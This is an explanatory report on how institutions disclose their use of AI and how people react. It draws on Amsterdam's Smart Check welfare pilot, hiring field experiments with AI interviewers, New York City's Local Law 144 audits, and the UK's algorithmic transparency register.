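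The city estimated the pilot's direct cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam also had more to report than cities that had tested less, and its failure drew international coverage. After cancelling the model, the city returned applicants to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased, without first fixing that bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". By June 2025 the city had postponed its promised report on human bias several times.

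The public register shows how quickly disclosure can become outdated. Its entry for Smart Check marks the system as out of use and was last edited in September 2025, nearly two years after the city stopped the pilot. But it still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and is better than staff at spotting applications to investigate, and it omits the pilot's results. Anyone who relied on it would think the city had abandoned a fairer and more accurate system for no reason. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's AI register, describes the wider danger that partial disclosure can look like accountability without providing any.

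Other Dutch agencies may not follow Amsterdam. In a November 2025 letter, the Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie (2025), the government department responsible for digital policy, accepted that agencies may have to withhold risk-selection algorithms, or leave out sensitive indicators, because fraudsters could use the details to adapt. Agencies must be able to justify doing so. The reporters' account of Smart Check mentions no applicant who gamed it, but a three-month pilot is too short to show whether disclosure helps fraudsters.

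### What a vignette leaves out

In a vignette experiment, participants react to a system whose quality the researcher has specified or left vague. In Amsterdam, nobody knew how good the system was until the city ran it on real applications, and the findings changed over time. In early 2023, an honest notice could have called the model fairer and more accurate than caseworkers, but by autumn that claim would have been false. An experiment that measured trust in the original notice would not show how people react when the agency has to retract it.

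Survey participants also rate a decision or procedure, but aren't asked whether the agency should be looking for fraud in this way at all. The Participation Council learned far more about Smart Check than any survey participant learns in a few minutes, and was still opposed. Its members also remembered the earlier scandals. Van der Vliet agreed that the caseworkers' process was discriminatory too, and said that the council had always said so. She did not see the choice as one between a fair human and a suspect machine, which is how it is presented in many experiments.

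The council could suggest variables but not refuse the pilot. This limited influence recalls the one rating in Starke and Lünich's experiment that fell even when humans stayed in charge. Weeks after Groot Wassink stopped the project, the city's executive proposed withdrawing the bylaw that had established the council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam*, 2024). There is no evidence that Smart Check was the reason.

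The published accounts of the pilot include no survey of the nearly 1,600 people whose applications the model scored. The council's opposition shows how organised advocates saw the pilot, but the applicants may have been angrier, indifferent or unaware. The city could have run a field experiment by telling a random half of the applicants about the model and then asking all of them how fairly the city had treated them.

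## Job applicants who know that AI will interview or score them

The published accounts of Amsterdam's pilot don't record what the welfare applicants thought of it. Job applicants are easier to study because recruitment firms deal with thousands of them, can assign them at random to different procedures, and can track who drops out, who takes the job and who stays.

### A voice interviewer in the Philippines

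The largest experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), ran from March to June 2025 with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible. The firm randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview by an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

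The AI and human groups received the same invitation, which gave a recruiter's name and did not mention AI. When the call began, the voice agent told applicants in the AI group that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the hiring decision. Applicants who completed the interview then took a test of language and analytical skills, and a recruiter used the interview and the test to decide whether to make an offer.

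| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

In relative terms, the AI group received 12% more offers, and 17% more of its members were still in the job after a month. Only 15% of the firm's recruiters had predicted more offers, and only 13% had predicted better retention. A later version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), also reports that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

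Applicants showed little sign of resentment. About 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Among those who received an offer, 92.1% accepted after an AI interview and 93.6% after a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. In a follow-up survey, the two groups rated the fairness of their interviews about the same and were equally willing to recommend the firm. The AI group found the conversation less natural, but 3.30% of them reported gender discrimination by the interviewer, compared with 5.98% of the human group. That finding is based on a small number of complaints, 62 in the AI group and 22 in the human group.

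Only 14% of the people who received the survey completed it, and those who had hung up on the AI may have been less likely to answer. Applicants might also flatter a firm they hope to work for, so the researchers sent some surveys before the hiring decision and some after it, and found no difference in the answers.

Among applicants who could choose their interviewer and did so, 78% picked the AI. Those who picked the AI scored slightly lower on the language and analytical tests than those who picked a human.

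Every AI interview began with disclosure, so the experiment can't separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of talking to software. The 5% who refused had already answered the phone, and nobody knows how many people would have ignored an invitation that mentioned AI. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, but the firm had no role in the analysis.

### Who finishes the application

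In two experiments in the American technology industry, applicants learned about the AI earlier, while they had little to lose by withdrawing. In the first, reported in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci advertised a real web developer job and received 726 applications. They emailed every applicant an invitation to type answers to five interview questions. About three in ten of the emails, chosen at random, said that AI software would evaluate the answers, and the rest said that a hiring team would. Both software and professional evaluators scored applications from each group, so each message was true but incomplete.

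| Share who completed the interview | Told that a hiring team would evaluate it | Told that AI would evaluate it |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 69% |
| Men | 60% | 48% |

Women were 18 percentage points more likely to finish when they expected AI rather than the hiring team, and men were 13 points less likely. Only about 170 of the applicants were women, so the true increase for them could be from 2 to 33 points. Overall, 58.3% of applicants finished when they expected the hiring team and 52.5% when they expected AI, a difference that could be chance. An employer who looked only at these totals would miss the opposite responses of women and men.

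Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci suspected that expectations of bias were the reason, so they surveyed 129 people who work in technology. Women expected more bias from human evaluators than from AI, while men expected no difference. Professional evaluators did score women well below men when they could see the applicants' names, but the gap disappeared when the names were hidden or shown together with the AI's scores.

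The same may not happen elsewhere. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (2026) reports an online experiment in which participants prepared a written application and decided whether to submit it for evaluation by humans, a language model or both. Involving the model, even alongside a human, reduced applications, and more so among women than men. The experiment was designed to study how people enter competitions and offered no real jobs, so participants may have thought less about the bias of an actual employer. Still, the two results point in opposite directions, so a firm shouldn't count on an AI notice to attract women.

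The second field experiment suggests telling applicants that AI will assess them may matter less than what they have to do. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators and received 3,296 applications. They invited 2,535 applicants to record answers to interview questions with no interviewer present. About half were told that AI would assess the recording and half that a hiring team would.

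Applicants who expected AI were 3 percentage points less likely to finish the recording, though the true effect probably lies between a 7-point decrease and a 1-point increase. Having to make a recording was a much bigger obstacle. Only 40% of those asked to record themselves finished, whereas 85% of a comparison group, who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, did so. Of the 94 people invited to a live online interview with a human, 68% took part. Well-qualified applicants dropped out too. Among those with a college degree, 41% of those asked to record themselves continued, compared with 87% of the comparison group.

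In a separate vignette experiment, people expected a firm using recorded interviews to invite more candidates, which would lower their own chances, and they thought the process was less fair. A firm that introduces recorded interviews and an AI notice in the same month could easily blame the notice for applicants it lost because of the recorded interviews.

### Performing for the machine

The applicants who stay may present themselves differently. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies of this with more than 13,000 participants. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), people who expected an AI to assess them tried to seem more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a human, because they believed that AI values analysis most.

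Suppose a woman applies for a job in a care home. She might tell a human recruiter how she calmed a frightened resident by sitting with him, but tell an AI which steps of the procedure she followed. Both answers are true, but the second hides the quality the home most needs. She is also guessing how the AI scores answers, and it may score the first answer higher.

This effect differs from those in the vignette experiments because applicants who learn about the AI in advance can change the evidence, while a reader who learns that AI helped a judge can only change her opinion of the ruling. Disclosure could therefore make a hiring decision worse even if it made the process seem more honest. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), a Harvard Business School Publishing article for managers, warns that employers may lose both authentic answers and diversity among the people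 they hire. It recommends designing the assessment to counteract the shift in applicants' behavior rather than abandoning AI.

It is less clear how much this changes who gets hired. In the web developer experiment, the AI notice had no systematic effect on applicants' interview scores. A different style may not affect scores, or five short written questions may leave applicants little room to change their style.

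Applicants in the Philippines also asked the voice agent fewer questions than they asked human interviewers, and made fewer of the small sounds that show a listener is paying attention. In interviews with humans, applicants who did more of either were less likely to receive an offer, so the AI may have helped some people by discouraging habits that recruiters hold against them. Asking fewer questions may also have left applicants knowing less about the job.

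### What people say about AI hiring

Survey results are much more negative. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, most Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, and around two in three said they would rather not apply to a company that used AI even to help with those decisions.

Psychologists explain applicants' reactions to hiring with a version of procedural fairness. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes how applicants judge a selection procedure partly by whether it relates to the job, gives them a chance to perform, is consistent, comes with an explanation and treats them with respect. Applicants might find an AI interviewer consistent but disrespectful. Experiments on highly automated interviews have found differences in how fair the interviews seem, how much control people feel they have and whether they sense another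 person there.

In vignette experiments by Lavanchy and colleagues (2023), applicants rated hiring by an algorithm alone as less fair than hiring that involved a human. The algorithm's performance was the same throughout, so these studies can't show whether people would give up human involvement for a more accurate system. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this with 1,919 American job seekers in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*

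Each participant saw eight pairs of invented hiring systems and picked the one they would rather face from each pair. The systems differed at random in who decided, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they included an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after rejection, or an independent audit for bias. Because each feature varied separately, the researchers could estimate how much it affected a system's chance of being picked.

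| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being picked (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides among those the AI lets through, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
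| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Job seekers valued having a human make the decision about as much as a 20-percentage-point cut in the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected. They valued the right to a human review no more when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified people than when it wrongly rejected 10%. If people wanted the review only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when mistakes were common. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may value such rights partly for their own sake, which fits Tyler's account of why respect matters. But participants never learned how well the review worked, and some may have assumed that a company with a bad system would run a bad review. Every system on offer also used AI somewhere, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have preferred no AI at all.

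Reassurance from the employer doesn't seem to help much. Piercy and Baumler surveyed nearly 250 people and found that applicants don't believe a company that calls its AI unbiased, and may even resent the claim, according to the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*. The women in the technology survey did expect less bias from AI, but they had reached that view without an employer's reassurance. Distrust also extends to AI that doesn't evaluate applicants. *First Impressions Always Last* (Stahl, Koch and Kranz, 2026) found that labelling a job description as written by AI can harm an employer's reputation with applicants, although people who like AI mind less.

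### Why applicants say one thing and do another

Two thirds of Americans say they would avoid an employer that uses AI in hiring, yet 78% of the Filipino applicants who had a choice picked the AI. Part of the reason is that refusing could mean losing a relatively well-paid job. The customer service jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month, where the minimum wage was between $125 and $260, and applicants in the AI group who hung up lost their chance. Weber's point that people may obey an authority without believing it is legitimate therefore applies to those who stayed on the line.

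Necessity can't explain why 78% chose the AI, because those applicants could have had a human interviewer. Convenient scheduling may have mattered to them as much as the type of interviewer. The page where they chose said that the AI could call "at your convenience", while a human interview depended on the recruiter's availability. Half of the successful applicants in the AI group had their interview within about eight hours of applying, compared with about twelve hours in the human group. Recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to make an offer after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one, but applicants couldn't have known that when they chose. Among people who applied in person at a recruitment centre, where flexible scheduling probably mattered less, 69% still picked the AI.

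Expected bias may explain some of the rest. Someone who has felt judged by recruiters for her accent, age or gender has less to lose from being assessed by a machine. The lower rate of reported gender discrimination in the Philippines is consistent with this, as is the behaviour of the women who applied for the web developer job. When a survey asks whether AI hiring is fair without saying what to compare it with, each respondent has to imagine the human recruiter, and many will imagine a good one.

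Real recruiters are often in a hurry, unlike the recruiters in vignettes, who have no queue of other applicants. In the Philippines, recruiters ended interviews early much more often than the AI did, and only a quarter of their interviews covered ten or more of the 14 possible topics, compared with half of the AI's. An applicant who wanted a chance to make her case had reason to prefer the AI.

The AI's role also differs, since the vignette studies get their lowest ratings for AI that decides alone, whereas the Philippine applicants knew that a human would decide. Behaviour and attitudes are consistent here, because job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment cared most about having a human make the decision, and the recruitment firm had kept that. The firm's results are weak evidence of how applicants would react to a system that rejected them before any human had looked at their file.

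Applicants surveyed in the Philippines were also more hopeful about AI than most Americans in opinion polls, with 47% expecting it to affect them positively at work and only 19% negatively. Among applicants who could choose their interviewer, 65% of those who expected AI to harm them picked the AI interviewer, compared with 77% of those who expected to benefit. These two percentages are rough because fewer than 200 people both answered the question and had a choice, but they suggest that a general opinion about AI is a poor guide to what someone does when a job is at stake.

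### Field experiments on disclosure itself

The three field experiments above cannot isolate the effect of disclosure, because the applicants in each were told who would interview or assess them. Other field experiments randomize disclosure, but at earlier steps, when an employer or service is still looking for candidates.

The clearest study is *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. It randomly assigned 4,562 jobseekers using a job-matching service to be told that AI had done the matching, that a human had, or nothing about the source. About a quarter fewer people took part in the AI group than in either of the other groups. People told nothing took part at about the same rate as people told a human had done the matching, so the attribution effect and the disclosure effect were about the same size. The simplest explanation is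 that jobseekers assume a human did the matching unless told otherwise.

That loss is much larger than the 3-point difference for recorded interviews, perhaps because the interview candidates had already invested more. They had sent off a CV and passed a first screening, which gave them a reason to carry on, while people who had only received a suggestion could ignore it. The paper attributes part of the response to jobseekers' expectations about competition, and people in the American technology surveys also expected more rivals when AI was involved. If expected competition is the main reason, many of those who stayed away may have done so because they thought their chances had fallen, not because they objected to the AI's legitimacy.

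Keppeler (2024), in *No Thanks, Dear AI!*, ran a similar test, a preregistered experiment in which a public organisation approached 2,000 potential recruits. Those who learned about the AI were less interested in the job. This is the closest evidence on government recruitment, but these people had not applied, so they had little to lose by saying no.

No field experiment from 2026 appears to have tested disclosure on job applicants whom an AI was already interviewing or scoring. Avery, Ip and colleagues came closest. They notified a random subset of thousands of real applicants about AI, but told the rest that humans would assess them. They explained that employers increasingly have a legal duty to tell applicants about AI. Such duties make the missing experiment harder to run, because an employer that must notify every applicant can't lawfully withhold notice from some of them.

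## Disclosure laws in practice: New York City's hiring law and the UK's register of algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City has required some employers to tell applicants about their use of AI. The city's Local Law 144 was the first law to make employers audit commercial hiring software for bias and publish the results. The UK government instead set up a public register of the algorithms its departments use. Both mandates produced very few disclosures at first, and outsiders cannot easily tell how many of the missing disclosures were unlawful.

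### Which tools the New York law covers

The city council passed the law in late 2021 as *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, delayed the start twice before issuing final rules in April 2023.

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool". This is software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The department's rules give "substantially assist" a narrow meaning, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A tool counts only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

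- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds

Suppose two firms buy the same program for scoring CVs. One gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview and references 30% each, so the law applies. The other gives the score 30% and the interview and references 35% each, so it doesn't have to publish anything or tell anyone, although a bad score could lead to an applicant's rejection at either firm. The applicant can't see the weights. The weights also don't determine much, since a recruiter with 300 CVs to read may simply follow the scores whatever the hiring policy says.

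According to SHRM, the American association for human resources staff, the council's first draft covered most such tools, and the drafters narrowed it late in the process.

### What an employer has to publish

An employer whose tool is covered by Local Law 144 must pay an independent auditor to test it every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. If a program passes 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. American employment lawyers use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, and a lower ratio can prompt an investigation for discrimination. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing the figure, though it may then have trouble under other laws.

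The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, where people can easily see it. It must also notify candidates in New York City that it will use the tool and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The employer can include this notice in the job advertisement or send it directly to the candidate.

The notice must also explain how to ask for a different selection process. DLA Piper describes this as a right to opt out, but employers don't have to grant the request unless another law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability. Most people who object to the software can be sure of avoiding it only by not applying.

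Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation. The law doesn't make clear whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so a large employer can't easily work out how much it might be fined for not notifying applicants. The city learns of violations mainly from complaints, and the law doesn't let job seekers sue. Applicants who never received a notice have little reason to complain, because they have little reason to suspect that they should have received one.

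### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) examined what the law had made public. In October and November 2023, about four months after it took effect, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a determined applicant might, but did not apply for any jobs.

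| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Under 5% had posted an audit and just over 3% a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The sample was not typical of the city's employers, and its biases run in different directions. Most firms were included because they had hired Cornell graduates or offered sought-after internships, so the study covers few of the shops, warehouses and restaurants where screening software may be used differently. The researchers also added employers whose audits they had found in a pilot search, which turned up 14. If all of those employers stayed on the list from which the final sample was drawn, about ten of the 18 audits probably belong to firms that were included because they had published one. A random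 sample might have produced an even lower share of employers with published audits.

However, the students could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Some of the seven employers that had posted an audit without a visible notice may have been notifying applicants by email.

The documents were hard to find even when they existed. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. Employers put the documents in website footers, careers pages and downloadable files, among privacy policies and diversity statements. Some of the notices students identified were statements that the firm did not use such tools or did not rely on them alone. Not relying on the tools alone isn't enough to exempt a firm from the law. One employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

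### Why silence isn't proof of a violation

The researchers call this result "null compliance". They could count the employers that had visibly complied, but they could not tell whether the rest had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool and nobody outside can check. They list seven situations that could explain a missing document, and the legal position differs considerably between them.

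| What may lie behind the silence | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one and has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool counts |
| It uses one and has decided that the tool doesn't count | Depends on whether it is right |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit and is keeping it back | Yes, if it is still using the tool |
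| It notifies applicants by email or post | Not over the notice |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Perhaps, since the audit summary must be easy to see |

The same uncertainty affects the compliance rate, because there is no figure for how many employers use a tool the law covers. The 5% is therefore a share of all the employers searched. If only one in ten of them used such a tool, about half of those would have complied.

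Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, emailed the employers on the study's behalf, and their replies suggest some of the reasons. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. The last said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, though it still used them elsewhere. In that case the law changed how the firm handled applicants and left it with nothing to disclose. The title of Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) suggests that the firm wasn't the only one to do so.

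More employers published audits later, and by early November 2024 researchers could collect 116 from across New York. That is still few for a city with so many large employers.

### What the state's auditors found

The law could have worked better if its enforcer had checked employers' own decisions. In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city department's first two years of enforcement (July 2023 to June 2025) "ineffective".

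The complaints system barely worked. The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. So a low number of complaints is weak evidence that few applicants had grounds to complain.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which it could have asked for help. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by the consultants Timko and Schmidt, also cites incomplete record-keeping and little enforcement on the city's own initiative.

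The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff across its divisions and write down its procedures. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The demonstrations could matter most, because an official who watches a recruiter work through scored CVs can judge whether the score decides the outcome, which an employer's website can't show.

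DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 to expect more investigations and higher fines. It is less clear how far the city has stepped up enforcement. When the employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) listed the main developments in this area in August 2026, in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, the one from New York was still the Comptroller's audit.

### Definitions, lawyers and a weak regulator

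The law's narrow definition is the best-supported explanation for New York's limited disclosure. Nearly all the employers that replied to the emails gave it as their reason, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Bias Laws Limited by Lack of Transparency in Tools* (2024) also reports that it allowed most employers to conclude that the law didn't cover them. But only 26 employers replied, and the other 365 didn't. Those that replied had an interest in giving a lawful reason, and a firm knowingly breaking the law would be unlikely to tell Consumer Reports. The definition could be the real cause for some firms and an excuse for others.

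Legal caution, unlike the definition, explains why firms would pay for an audit and then not publish it. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in the new auditing industry. Several auditors said that clients with tools covered by the law had bought an audit and declined to post it. The interviewees also thought that many hiring tools, perhaps most, had an impact ratio below 0.8 for some group. In the published audits, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8.

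A gap that wide suggests that employers mostly publish good results, though they may instead have pooled data in a flattering way or replaced biased tools before the audit. The published audits also left out a fifth of the ratios, many of them for Indigenous applicants, because the rules allow audits to exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and didn't reply when they asked why.

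A lawyer might well advise a firm not to post its audit. The fine for not posting one is at most about half a million dollars a year and has seldom looked likely. If a firm publishes an impact ratio of 0.6, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use it as evidence in a discrimination suit that costs the firm far more. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish audit results but does not protect them if the results are used against them in court.

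Weak enforcement makes both of these less risky for employers. It probably doesn't cause silence on its own, since an employer needs some reason to stay silent before the chance of getting caught matters. But an active regulator would have forced firms to defend their reading of the definition, and some would have backed down. A shortage of auditors may have delayed a few employers in 2023, when the trade was new, but it can hardly explain silence two years later. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on algorithms in hiring, told SHRM that the law was "absolutely toothless" and attributed the low numbers to how much employers can decide for themselves.

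### The UK's register of algorithms

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in for each algorithmic tool. The records, published on the government's website, cover what the tool does, why the body uses it, how it affects decisions and what data it uses. The government first published the template in November 2021 for voluntary use, and made records mandatory for central departments on February 6, 2024.

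The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out who must publish records. The requirement applied first to sixteen ministerial departments and HMRC, then to the remaining departments and to agencies that deal with the public, such as the Prison and Probation Service. Local councils and police forces may publish records but don't have to. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in its *Response* to a request for information that it had received just two records from police forces.

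A tool needs a record if it deals directly with the public or has "a significant influence" on decisions that affect people. This definition is much broader than New York's and covers any tool that "meaningfully assists" a decision, including one that only sorts cases or produces a score for an official to consider. The policy's examples include software that scores people for benefit eligibility. They also include a program that reads handwritten application forms, because it might misread some people's writing and cause them to lose a place. Both of the CV-scoring firms in the earlier example would have to publish records if they were government departments.

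There are still gaps. The policy exempts civil servants' occasional use of tools such as Microsoft Copilot to transcribe and summarise meetings. A caseworker who pastes a claimant's letters into the same program comes close to letting it influence a decision, but the department may not have "deployed" anything to record. The English tax judge disclosed this kind of use in his own ruling.

Departments can also withhold information they could refuse to release under freedom of information law, for reasons such as national security or the risk that people would game the tool. Under the policy, they should usually publish less detail in these cases and only rarely leave out a tool altogether.

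Records in the UK register are general, so a claimant can't learn from one whether AI was used on her own file. New York's notice, when it is given, at least goes to the person it concerns.

### How many records appeared, and when

| Date | Records on the register | |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 6 | Three months after publication became mandatory |
| January 2025 | 33 | 18 of them from central government |
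| Early May 2025 | 59 | |
| Late May 2025 | over 70 | |
| April 2026 | 125 | After a deadline of the end of 2025 for departments |
| Latest count, undated | 136 | From 73 public bodies |

The first figure follows from the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), which reported 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. The whole British public sector had therefore produced six records in more than two years of mostly voluntary use. The January 2025 count of central government records comes from PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025).

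Six was clearly far fewer than the number of tools in use. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, surveyed 87 public bodies for a March 2024 report and found that 37% of them, or about 32, had already deployed AI. Some of their tools would fall outside the standard, but probably not most.

In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk and that "too few departments" were reporting openly on algorithms that help to make decisions. Officials from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which ran the register, agreed that more records were needed and said that progress had sped up. The committee asked the department to write within six months about which departments were complying.

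The department set a target for departments to publish records, by the end of 2025, for every tool they had identified as of March that year. *Working in the open*, an official timeline from the Government Digital Service, records that they met this target. By the spring of 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD AI observatory's website.

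*The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, by the research group Tesseract, gives the highest count, 136 records. The page has no date, but its count is higher than April's and probably closest to the total in late 2026. No public body had more than six records. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most of the country's benefits, had six, and the Money and Pensions Service, a much smaller body that gives financial guidance, had five. Tesseract's list of the six bodies with the most records did not include HMRC or the Home Office, which handles visas and asylum.

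The government abolished the department behind the register in the summer of 2026 and split its work between other departments, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. Whichever minister takes on the register will also be responsible for chasing those who haven't published.

### Why the records came slowly

The definition can't explain much of the delay, since it covers almost any tool that matters to the public. But departments still decide which of their tools fit it. The 2025 target applied to tools that they had "identified", so a department that overlooked a tool or judged it too minor would still have met the target. Like the Cornell team, British researchers don't know how many records should exist, so they can't calculate what share of tools the register covers.

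Lack of staff is a stronger explanation in the UK than in New York. About half of the digital and data jobs that the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled, and 70% of the bodies in the audit office's survey said that they struggled to recruit or keep people with AI skills. Filling in a record takes somebody who understands the tool, and that person is usually needed for other work. The government's response suggests that it also sees the problem as a lack of staff rather than refusal by departments. In May 2025 it shortened and clarified the template, partly so that teams would need fewer drafts, and in July it began offering public bodies individual help with mapping their tools.

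Enforcement was also light, and the policy provides for no fines. In February 2025 the government added the standard to the rules that departments must follow to get approval for digital spending, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025). This gave officials a way to delay a project whose department hadn't published. Departments could also satisfy a separate official commitment by showing how they planned to publish, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*. That was lenient, since they were already required to publish. In January 2026 the department was still being asked how it enforced compliance, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

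The number of records nearly quadrupled in the 15 months after January 2025. During that time departments faced the spending rule, the committee's criticism and a public deadline, and received a simpler template and more help. Because these changes overlapped, the figures can't show whether pressure or help had more effect. Departments had published few records when the standard was mandatory but came with neither pressure nor help, and almost none when it was voluntary.

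Caution about revealing secrets probably delayed some records. The exemptions, like the Dutch policy on risk-selection algorithms, let a department withhold how a tool flags suspicious visa applications or tax returns. These tools also have some of the most serious consequences for the people they flag. The low counts for HMRC and the Home Office would be consistent with such caution, but equally with departments covering a large system in one record or publishing late.

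### Is it fear of how people will react?

Employers and agencies have reason to expect a bad reaction if they disclose that they use AI. In the experiment with a job-matching service, about a quarter fewer people took part when told that AI had matched them. Schilke and Reimann found that people lost trust whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a legal duty to disclose doesn't prevent the loss. It could therefore be rational for an institution to hide its AI for fear of the public's reaction, but this is not evidence that any did.

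There is almost no direct evidence that organisations withheld disclosures because they feared the public's reaction. None of the employers' replies that Wright and colleagues report mention applicants' feelings. Auditors whose clients withheld results are better witnesses, since they had no reason to protect those clients, but the researchers use their accounts to explain the withholding by the risk of lawsuits. In Britain, concern about the public's reaction was raised as an argument for openness. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, told the Public Accounts Committee that spreading AI through public services without keeping people's trust could cause a backlash. Officials promised to become "demonstrably trustworthy". No department told the committee that it had held back a record for fear of bad publicity, though departments would be unlikely to admit this.

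New York employers posted fewer notices than audits, 13 against 18, which may mean that fear of lawsuits wasn't their only reason for staying quiet. A notice contains no impact ratios, so it gives a rejected applicant's lawyer much less to use than an audit does, and employers worried only about lawsuits should have been more willing to post one. Applicants are the people who read notices, so employers might have worried about their reaction. They might also have sent notices by email, which the students couldn't see, or wanted to avoid handling requests for another process. A difference of five documents is weak evidence in any case.

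The auditors could better test why firms don't publish, because they know the results of unpublished audits. A firm whose tool scored above 0.8 for every group has little to fear from a court. If many such firms also withheld their audits, legal caution would seem a poor explanation, and fear of how applicants or customers would react a more likely one. If nearly all the unpublished audits had bad results, it would be hard to separate fear of a lawsuit from fear of a news story, because the same figures would cause both.

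In March 2026 the British government assessed how well the records in its algorithm register increase people's understanding of government algorithms and their trust in them. According to the official timeline, which gives no results, the government did this by analysing published records. That method can show how clearly departments write, but finding out whether the records increase trust requires asking the people who read them.

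### Illinois, Colorado and the European Union

Newer laws try to avoid some of New York's problems. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024, and since January 1, 2026, employers there have had to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline. The amendment also forbids them to use AI in a way that discriminates, as Cunningham and Witt explain. It has no test like New York's "substantially assist", so employers must give notice even if a manager gives the AI's output little weight. This closes the main loophole in New York's law. Illinois doesn't require an audit or published results, so employers risk less by disclosing that they use AI. Anyone who thinks an employer broke the rule can complain to the state's human rights agency.

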